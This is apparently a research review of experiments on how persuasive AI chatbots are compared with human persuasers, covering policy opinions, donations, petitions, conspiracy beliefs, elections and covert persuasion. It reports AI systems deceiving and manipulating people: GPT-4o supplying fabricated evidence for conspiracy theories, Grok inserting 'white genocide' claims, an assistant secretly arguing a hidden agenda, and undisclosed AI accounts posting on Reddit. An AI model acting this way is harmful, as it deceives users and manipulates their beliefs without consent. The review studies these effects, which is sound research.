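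For the third group, the researchers recruited 56 competitive debaters, who train to produce factual arguments quickly. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions they expected to argue best, and the other human groups had to argue the same ones. The debaters also had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research.

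The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. Half of them had held about 10,000 or more conversations with the public. They had a week to prepare without pay and earned £140 an hour during the sessions.

In each group except the first, persuaders competed for four prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned £15 per conversation multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would get £7.50. The debaters averaged about £8.50.

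| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Practice in live conversations | Effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 3 hours | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 1.5 hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | None | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Each lead has a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation for any of them. Expertise clearly helped in this task, since debaters beat randomly chosen people by 3.6 points, but AI beat the debaters by a larger margin of 4.6 points.

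Averages could still hide a few people who matched the AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each of the 275 persuaders in the first two experiments, counting 43 debaters twice because they returned for the second. The best of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's average in those experiments. The method pulls each person's result towards their group's average. This is sensible when a debater held only about 18 conversations, but it makes a real outlier harder to spot. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 results were above the AI's by a statistically significant margin. If every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI, about 16 would have passed that test by chance. The data show no sign of a human equal to the AI, but each person held too few conversations to rule one out.

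AI also led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable, perhaps because the second group had less room to become more favourable.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

People have become better at board games by studying programs that beat them. To test whether the same works for persuasion, the researchers invited the debaters back, and 43 returned. In two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI, read its instructions and reviewed their own earlier conversations, which now showed how far each participant had moved. They could also stop at any point in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written. None of the persuaders had previously received feedback on how persuasive they had been.

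After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive. They still produced the largest human effect in the experiments, 9.7 points, and the AI's lead narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. The table gives the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters as 4.6 points rather than 6.0 because it uses the AI's average over all three experiments, which was lower than its result in the first. The coaching lasted only eight hours, so the result is weak evidence of what a year of working with such a tool could do.

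The other approach was to handicap the AI by slowing it down and shortening its replies. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. Over six turns, that adds up to more than 1,700 words from the AI and a little over 300 from a debater. For the second experiment, the researchers made a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before sending each reply of about 51 words.

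Getting the length right took some work, because the models followed word limits only loosely. The researchers changed the requested length every day to correct for what the model had written so far:

requested length = (debaters' average − share of conversations completed × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share completed)

Suppose the target is 51 words and the AI has averaged 57 after half of the conversations. The formula then gives (51 − 0.5 × 57) ÷ 0.5 = 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51 if the model complied.

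The slowed AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). It did 4.2 points worse than the AI at full speed. Participants were randomly assigned to the two versions, so this is good evidence that the speed and length of an AI's replies cause much of its lead. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

### Why the number of claims may not be the cause

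Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed and length matter because they let an AI fit more facts into a conversation. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the AI was slowed down, their scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, while their scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much.

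The researchers also compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect across 13 conditions, some human and some AI. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). When they analysed individual conversations and controlled for the number of claims, the remaining difference in persuasive effect between the AI at full speed and people was small enough to be due to chance.

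But these are 13 averages, and the conditions with more claims also had longer replies, faster replies and usually a different kind of writer. Anything that increased with the number of claims would fit the averages about as well. Longer messages can include more examples and answers to objections, with or without checkable facts.

The comparison between the coached debaters and the slowed AI fits the claims account badly. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, so they must have been making between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The researchers used a logarithmic scale, on which every halving counts the same, and the AI lost about 2.6 points per halving when its claims fell from 37 to 12. At that rate, it should still have beaten the debaters by about three and a half points. This calculation is rough, but the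 predicted gap is well outside the interval around the actual tie. The debaters seem to have got more out of each claim than the AI did, perhaps by choosing better claims or by putting something else into their messages, which averaged a little over 60 words after coaching.

Participants' beliefs about who they were talking to may also have affected the results. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they believe their partner is an AI. A 294-word reply that arrives in under a second is a fairly strong hint that no person typed it. Participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points more human, so they may have argued back more. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask people whether they had talked to a human, because most took part several times and the question could have affected their later conversations. An experiment that told half of the participants at each speed who was writing would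 separate the two explanations.

If information does explain AI's lead, the result is partly reassuring. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who considers it good news that people respond to facts, because a persuader who needs evidence is limited by what the evidence supports. That limit depends on the facts being true, and in these experiments some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues add that much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so AI should be compared with whatever persuasion it replaces.

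### Asking for money

The first three experiments measured opinions, but the petition experiments had found that an effect on opinions can be a poor guide to an effect on actions. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity to suit the canvassers, who came from AppcoUK, a British fundraising company that had collected £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked for about ten minutes with one of 18 canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

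Claude had a different prompt this time. Earlier work by the same group had found that conversations full of general information were less effective at getting people to act, so the researchers told the model to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with a control chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. (The June version of the paper gave 17.2 and 6.4 pence.)

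The evidence that AI was more effective is stronger than the evidence that it was about three times as effective. In the June version, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0 to 12.8 pence. The ratio would be very large if the true effect were near the bottom of that range, and much smaller if it were near the top. Claude's lead over the canvassers was clearer, at 10.8 pence with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

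The June version also breaks down the gap. The share of people who gave something was six percentage points higher after talking to Claude than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave donated about 13 pence more on average. The second figure is harder to interpret because Claude and the canvassers persuaded different people to give. The first comparison includes everyone, so it doesn't have this problem.

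Participants also rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all of them, although its instructions covered only one. The largest differences were 15.0 points for getting people to make specific plans to give and 12.6 points for working up from small commitments to larger ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is broadly good at fundraising. But people who enjoyed the chat could equally have given their partner high marks for everything, and participants did rate Claude as more enjoyable and more empathetic than the canvassers.

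### How much remained after several months

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone from the four experiments to answer the same questions again. Typically, about ten months had passed since the conversation in the first two experiments, and about five in the third. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. About four and a half months after their conversation, participants in the donation experiment received another £1 and the same choice, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on what they gave.

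In the 2025 experiments, more than a third of a conversation's effect remained after a month. The two studies differ in models and issues, but together they suggest that the effect of a single conversation keeps fading well after the first few weeks. So little of it was left by September that any lasting lead over human persuaders would have been small in absolute terms.

The researchers preregistered the original experiments but not this follow-up, and people who return to a survey months later may differ from those who don't. Even so, large lasting effects would probably have been visible. The follow-up can't show whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen an effect, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future work. In the quiz experiments, the models became less persuasive with repetition, but those rounds took place within a short time.

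### Objections and the researchers' replies

Linch accepts that AI won these contests but calls the set-ups contrived, and rates AI's general persuasive ability between that of an average person and an average professional. Part of the disagreement comes from Linch's much broader definition of persuasion.

All of the conversations were in text, which suits AI. If AI's lead comes from how much it can write in a minute, speech should reduce that lead, because a voice assistant can't usefully talk much faster than a person can listen. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that spoken and face-to-face conversations might favour people, especially in courtrooms and negotiations, where rapport and a speaker's standing count for more. They also cite evidence that the medium may make little difference. In one study, political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in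 text, and in another, attentive listening over video did not make persuaders more effective. Neither study tested an AI against a person face to face.

The typed format suited the canvassers least, because they usually work on doorsteps and in the street, where they can read a face and adjust their tone. They did slightly worse than the tournament winners, who had been ordinary people a few weeks earlier, although the difference is within the margin of error. That suggests that much of what canvassers know doesn't help them in a typed chat. The experiments therefore show that AI beats professional canvassers at typed conversation, but they don't show how the two would compare at the door. Typed persuasion also happens outside experiments, and the revised paper cites research on campaigns that text people to get them to vote.

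The website may also have slowed the human persuaders. They couldn't paste in text, which kept them from using a chatbot to write their replies but also from preparing passages in advance. They also couldn't start typing while waiting for an answer. The researchers concede that people might do better with prepared material. They also note that all of the human persuaders were strangers to the participants, and that an AI that beats a stranger may not beat someone the listener knows and trusts.

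Linch considers the paper's claim about fundraising substantially overstated because the donations were tiny. According to the charity's own figures, AppcoUK's donors had given about £36.50 each on average, whereas participants in the experiment were dividing up a £1 bonus they had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the behaviour as real but low-stakes, and say that AI's persuasiveness may be different for large or regular donations, for votes or for following public-health advice.

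Finally, the participants were paid about £12 an hour to listen. They could leave after the second turn, but most stayed much longer. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is the hard part of persuasion. According to Techdirt, Stafford similarly says of the 14-minute conversations that people can decide whether to open themselves to persuasion at all. Hackenburg and colleagues largely agree, writing that such long conversations are hard to reproduce without paying people, and that the number of people who see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. They are less convinced that people will protect themselves by learning to dismiss AI-written arguments, since labelling a message as AI-generated has not so far made it less persuasive.

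## Experiments on beliefs, votes and actions

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that conspiracy beliefs resist correction because believers often know a great deal about their theory, and general rebuttals rarely answer the particular evidence that convinced them. The usual account in psychology has long been that people hold these beliefs to satisfy a need for certainty, control or a feeling of being special, so evidence should do little to change their minds.

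### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In their two main experiments, American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then received the rating and the participant's reasons, with instructions to argue the participant out of the belief. If someone wrote that burning jet fuel can't melt steel, for instance, the model could reply that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. The two exchanged three rounds of messages in about eight minutes, then the participant rated the sentence again. The control group talked with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

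Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7) and 12.3 points more in the second (10.1 to 14.7). In both, people who discussed their theory lost about a fifth of their confidence in it. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Those who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, by 5.8 points.

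The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months and found no sign that the effect had faded. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories had also dropped slightly and stayed lower. In the British experiments on political opinions, however, more than half of a conversation's effect had gone within a month. One possible reason for the difference is that a specific rebuttal stays useful whenever the person thinks about the theory again, while someone who has changed their mind about a policy keeps hearing arguments from the other side.

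A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. These claims were far more accurate than the ones GPT-4o made when researchers told it to fill political arguments with facts. Investigators and journalists have spent decades answering the best-known conspiracy theories, so the model had plenty of sound material to draw on.

### The correction and later tests

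In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems in the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September. The number of screened participants fell from 2,190 to 2,094, and the reduction in belief remained about 20%. The 16.8 and 12.3 point figures come from the original paper, so the corrected values may differ slightly.

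Other experiments make it unlikely that the main result depended on those errors. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced it twice at Dartmouth College. The original team and its collaborators have obtained similar results on particular topics. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues describe one case in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) describe another in *Dialogues on Democracy*, which studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. It compared a chatbot that tailored its information to the person's claims with one that also appealed to the person's values. Both reduced belief, with no significant difference between them.

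*Just the Facts*, the experiment in which the effect weakened when researchers barred the AI from using evidence, also ruled out several other explanations. The effect persisted when participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the chat as a debate, when they told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, and when a single tailored message replaced the conversation.

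Chatbots' effect on conspiracy beliefs also doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect persisted when participants thought they were talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which labelled the same kind of model as either an AI or a person, concludes that the chatbots succeeded despite the AI label. Tomaino found roughly the opposite in conversations about matters of taste, where people gave way more readily to an AI. The label may matter less than the argument when there are facts to check.

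Conspiracy theories that are only days old are harder to counter because little evidence against them has been gathered. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within two weeks of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The 1,514 participants all held conspiratorial views of these events. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a language model about the event reduced belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. It also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a static list of the known facts did. Unlike the single message in *Just the Facts*, the list did not address each person's particular suspicions. Together, the results suggest that replying to a person's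 own reasons matters more than having a long exchange, though the list also contained less argument, which may partly explain its weaker effect.

Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model used less evidence than in conversations about older theories, put more emphasis on what was still unknown, and encouraged people to rely on credible sources. The CDC gives officials similar advice for the first hours of an emergency. The conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation of the shooting, perhaps because officials had barely offered one.

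It is unclear whether the conversations made people less suspicious of later events. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, participants who had been through the debunking chat had about half the odds of thinking the truth would stay hidden from most people. But the researchers had not preregistered the original Trump experiment. In a preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about a shooting at a Michigan church, although belief in conspiracies generally was 3.3 points lower.

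### Talking people into conspiracy theories

The same technique also works for promoting conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so that belief could move either way. They then randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued for or against the theory, and allowed both AIs to lie. The four experiments included 3,996 people, and about nine in ten of the theories were false.

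In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, though the difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9, and it almost never refused to promote a theory. One participant's confidence that the government uses chemicals sprayed from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

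The averages don't show that large shifts in belief were more common toward the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their conspiracy theory shifted by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative and its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI increased more after talking to it.

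Afterwards, the researchers told this group that the AI had misled them, and a second chat corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The participant who believed in the spraying ended at 10%. This shows that the new beliefs could be reversed, but learning of the deception could itself have reduced belief. Someone misled outside an experiment may also never get such a correction.

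In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of plainly false claims in its case for the conspiracy theories fell to 5.9%, from 22.8% in the second experiment, and the effect of that case shrank to 4.6 points. Its case against the theories was about as persuasive as before, at 11.0 points. In the British policy experiments, however, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive. A plausible reason for the difference is that both sides of a policy debate usually have true facts to use, whereas a false conspiracy theory has few. The remaining 4.6-point effect shows that even mostly accurate claims can make someone's belief less accurate if the model selects them to support a false conclusion.

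An instruction like this protects people only if whoever deploys the model chooses to include it. Refusal is a stronger safeguard, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

### Candidates in three elections

Hause Lin and colleagues applied the method to national elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*. *Nature* published the paper in December 2025, alongside the British experiments in *Science*. The researchers randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that promoted one of the leading candidates, then measured changes in their opinions and voting intentions. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the experiments covered the 2024 US presidential election, with more than 2,300 participants two months before the vote, and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential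 elections.

Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over two points towards him. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports shifts of around ten points in Canada and Poland. People whose chatbot favoured their own candidate became more committed. If voters mostly pick chatbots that agree with them, the chatbots could strengthen existing loyalties instead of changing votes.

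The smaller American shifts may reflect how settled people's opinions of Trump and Harris already were. A smaller experiment on a less partisan issue, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, is consistent with this. Sceptics moved nearly 15 points after talking to a chatbot that supported the measure (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions*).

Some participants also changed how they said they would vote. Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters* quotes a press account in which one in 21 Americans who had not planned to vote for Harris said they would after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, and one in 35 switched to Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland, about one in ten switched. Some of them might have switched anyway, so these figures may overstate the chatbots' effect. About a third of the shift in opinion remained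 when the researchers contacted participants again weeks later.

The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that David Rand, a senior member of the team, considers the effects large enough to sway a significant share of voting decisions. Petrova reports that the American shift was considerably larger than campaigns usually get from video advertisements or flyers. But, as with the campaign video that Chen, Kalla and Le tested, the conversation took more of people's time, and the figures for advertisements come from other research. Nature Asia, which carries the journal's press release, cautions that the effects may differ in a real campaign because participants knew that the AI was trying to persuade them. The researchers also paid participants and measured their stated intentions, not actual votes.

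Facts mattered here too, as more than half of the persuasive effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence. In every model tested, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more false statements than those that supported left-wing ones, although both had instructions to stay factual. A chatbot might, for example, credit the wrong government with an economic result. The less accurate chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive.

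### Signing petitions

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in April 2026, measured what people did, not just how they said in a survey that they would vote. The researchers collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults, each of whom was randomly assigned a real petition on a subject such as nuclear war, facial recognition, child poverty or the treatment of mother pigs. An AI then tried to persuade them to sign in a conversation of about seven minutes, while control participants discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The AI had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade people, but the researchers told everyone afterwards.

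The first experiment, in September 2025, used five models and three types of prompt. One asked for information about the petition, another asked for information about the organisation behind it, and the third was drawn at random from a pool of 200. Overall, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave the organisation about eight pence more of their bonus. When participants could redirect money they had raised to a different charity, those in the persuasion group were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it where it was.

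The AI was less successful at persuading participants to make an effort. They could raise three pence for the organisation with each click, up to 100 clicks. The AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was not statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

In the second experiment, in March 2026, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points. The researchers tested eight strategies, with about 1,000 people assigned to each. They had changed the strategies and some of the models and petitions since the first experiment, so the result doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in six months.

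| Strategy | What the model tried to do | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Planning | Settle when, where and how the person would act | 21.2 |
| Growing commitment | Lead from shared values to an intention, then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotion | Arouse empathy and anger with vivid images | 16.2–20.6 |
| Identity | Treat the person as someone who acts on their values | 16.2–20.6 |
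| Regret | Have the person imagine how doing nothing would feel | 16.2–20.6 |
| Impact | Show what one person's action achieves | 16.2–20.6 |
| Information | Present facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

All eight strategies worked, and the best was only 7.5 points ahead of the worst, though the differences were larger than chance would readily produce. Much of the effect may therefore come from something every conversation had in common, such as several minutes of attention to the cause and a direct request. No group read a short written appeal instead, so the experiments don't show how much of the effect depended on using an AI.

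### Changing minds and getting people to act

The information prompt did worst at getting signatures but was among the best at changing opinions. In the first experiment, its effect on support for the petition was almost three times that of the random prompts, while its effect on signing was about the same as theirs. Across the conditions in each experiment, the average amount participants said they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87 and 0.85) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

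The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. With only eight strategies, the second correlation has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. Both correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so people whose opinions changed may still have been more likely to sign than people whose opinions didn't. The random assignment of the information prompt gives better support for the claim that a good way to change minds can be a mediocre way to get signatures.

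Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the split to differences in who responded. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. Many supporters of a cause have never acted on it. They don't need convincing, but a plan or a direct request may get them to act.

An invented example shows how this could produce the results. Of 1,000 people, 400 already support a petition and 600 don't. A conversation full of facts moves the 600 half a point towards support on a seven-point scale and produces 80 extra signatures, so average support rises by 0.3 points and signing by 8 percentage points. Another conversation, which asks supporters to decide when they will sign, changes nobody's opinion but produces 120 extra signatures, a rise of 12 percentage points. A researcher who measured only attitudes would choose the first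 conversation, even though the second produces more signatures.

The analysis of supporters and non-supporters was exploratory. Supporters had less room to move up the scale, but the researchers found that this ceiling couldn't account for the pattern. The information prompt still raised signing by 16.2 points, about four-fifths of the average for the other strategies, so it would be an overstatement to say that information persuades and other appeals mobilise.

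### Vaccination and other costly actions

Participants could sign a petition in a minute, as soon as the chat ended. Vaccinating a child takes an appointment, a journey and sometimes money, and some people drop out at each stage. Suppose a conversation makes 20 more parents in every 100 intend to vaccinate, but only half of them book an appointment and half of those attend. That would mean five more vaccinations per 100 parents. The appointments would also come a week or a month after the conversation, when its effect may have faded. Hackenburg and colleagues say that vaccination and other higher-stakes behaviour need separate tests.

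Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, ran a trial of messages about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers and some others. It enrolled 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose child had not had the vaccine or might not have. In a first survey, parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100 on average. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to receive no message, receive leaflet-style material from their government or talk with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version answered in its usual long style and another in no more than three sentences at a time.

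| Group | Immediate effect on intention (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.70 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Chatbot, short replies | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.49 |

All three raised intentions at first. After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect, while the government material still had a modest one. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated.

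The trial is a fairer test of a chatbot's practical value than a comparison with small talk, because health services already have written material they can give people. It doesn't prove that chatbots can't increase vaccination. Parents had rated how likely they were to vaccinate within 12 months, but the last survey came after six weeks, so some may not have got round to it yet. At three minutes, the conversations were also less than half as long as those about petitions. Parents assigned to a chatbot dropped out more often. In the two chatbot groups, 72 opened the survey but never gave a final rating, compared with 20 in the other two groups. The researchers used statistical methods to estimate the missing answers, but the difference suggests that some parents would rather not discuss vaccines with an AI.

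*Human-AI dialogue research*, a list of work by Rand, Pennycook and Costello's team, includes another HPV project. According to its title, AI dialogues "effectively address" parents' concerns. Easing a concern is a step towards vaccination, but the trial by Sehgal and colleagues shows how easily such a gain can disappear before anyone visits a clinic.

Chatbots that were part of a health service have had better results on health behaviour. Sehgal and colleagues cite two randomised trials in China in which such chatbots increased pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing. Neither chatbot was a large language model, and both relied at least partly on fixed rules. The services could also help people complete the next step. That help may have mattered more than anything the chatbots said, though the trials differ from the HPV experiment in too many ways to be sure.

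Evacuating differs even more from signing a petition. A household may need a car, somewhere to stay and everyone's agreement, and it has to decide within hours. People in danger also have a reason to act that petition signers don't, so a conversation could have a larger or smaller effect than in these experiments. The planning strategy is probably the closest to good warning practice, because it has people decide when, where and how they will act. Mileti and Sorensen similarly say a flood warning should name the places to go. The strategy worked well for an action that took one click, but we can't infer much from that about how well it would work for a family with no car.

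## Evidence from ordinary use and real campaigns

In nearly all experiments, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot and chose the subject. Outside a study, a would-be persuader has to get people to start a conversation or wait for a suitable subject to come up in an existing one. It is easy to notice when a chatbot forces the subject. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues tested what a company could achieve more discreetly.

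### Eight weeks of covert argument

Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in 1,000 enrolled. Participants had four weeks to get used to the service, and then the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, while the other 1,738 had an ordinary assistant. In the final survey, 632 of the people with the ordinary assistant had one openly persuasive chat about basic income, and everyone else had a control chat.

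Under the hidden instruction, the assistant could raise basic income only if the conversation had already touched on something like jobs, money or taxes. It could argue for the idea at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences. For example, someone asking how to budget after losing a job might get help with the budget and then a remark that regular payments to everyone would soften such shocks.

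All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, but basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had held at least one conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. People whose assistant favoured the policy averaged 3.0 such conversations, and those whose assistant opposed it averaged 1.8. Some of these mentions contained no real argument. The assistant argued its assigned side at least once with 44% of the group.

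| Measure of the shift towards the assistant's side | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion (95% interval) | One overt conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Hypothetical ballot (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The stealth effect is at the edge of what the experiment could detect, because its interval touches zero. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant based on a preregistered one-sided test, which can detect only movement towards the assistant's side. On the hypothetical ballot, the effect is indistinguishable from zero. Even an effect of 0.069, the upper end of the interval, would be less than a fifth of the overt one, so the experiment is good evidence against a large stealth effect but weak evidence for a small one.

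The timing of the measurements somewhat exaggerates the tenfold gap. Participants in the overt chat rated basic income immediately afterwards, while many in the stealth group had last heard about it days or weeks before. In the British experiments of 2025, around 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded as much, it would fall to about 0.14 SD, still four times the stealth effect. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

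The stealth effect was weak only partly because the assistant's argument came up rarely. Being in the stealth group raised the chance of hearing the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's overall effect of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on those who heard it, or about a fifth of the overt effect, assuming the instruction did nothing to anyone else. The message was also short, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

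In a pilot on the same service, participants were paid to discuss social media with an assistant, so the subject was certain to come up. The assistant either secretly argued for the benefits of social media or gave a balanced account. The secret advocacy shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later and no longer detectable after nine weeks. The pilot was not preregistered and concerned a different topic, but it suggests that a hidden agenda can work reasonably well once people are discussing the relevant subject.

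Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give stealth persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to many everyday questions. Money and work came up in 4.5% of conversations on the service, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. The researchers therefore expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. But the experiment did not test cases where the user raises the political topic, such as a voter asking a chatbot about a candidate.

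Participants in the stealth group rated the assistant 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost of covert persuasion. Use did not detectably fall, though the weekly payments could have hidden a decline.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Participants in that experiment had consented and knew they might encounter persuasive information. But between November 2024 and March 2025, a University of Zurich team secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit debate forum ChangeMyView, experimenting on its users without their consent. The team summarised the experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Moderators later released the AI accounts' comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026).

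For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, an AI judge ranked them in a tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay. The system had three versions. The generic version received no personal information. The personalised version used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models estimated from their earlier posts. The third version used a GPT-4o model trained on comments that had received a "delta", the mark users give to a comment that changed their view.

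The accounts received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. The personalised version succeeded 18% of the time and the generic version 17%, compared with about 3% for human users. The personalised version ranked in the 99th percentile of individual users. Its narrow lead over the generic version is consistent with the small gains from personal details in the British experiments.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks from those numbers. The human baseline includes whatever users wrote, some of which may have been dashed off, while each AI comment was chosen as the best of 16. Deltas come from people who have asked to hear the other side, and nobody checked whether their views stayed changed. The reported rates probably leave out many of the AI comments, since 137 deltas across all 1,532 would be only about 9%.

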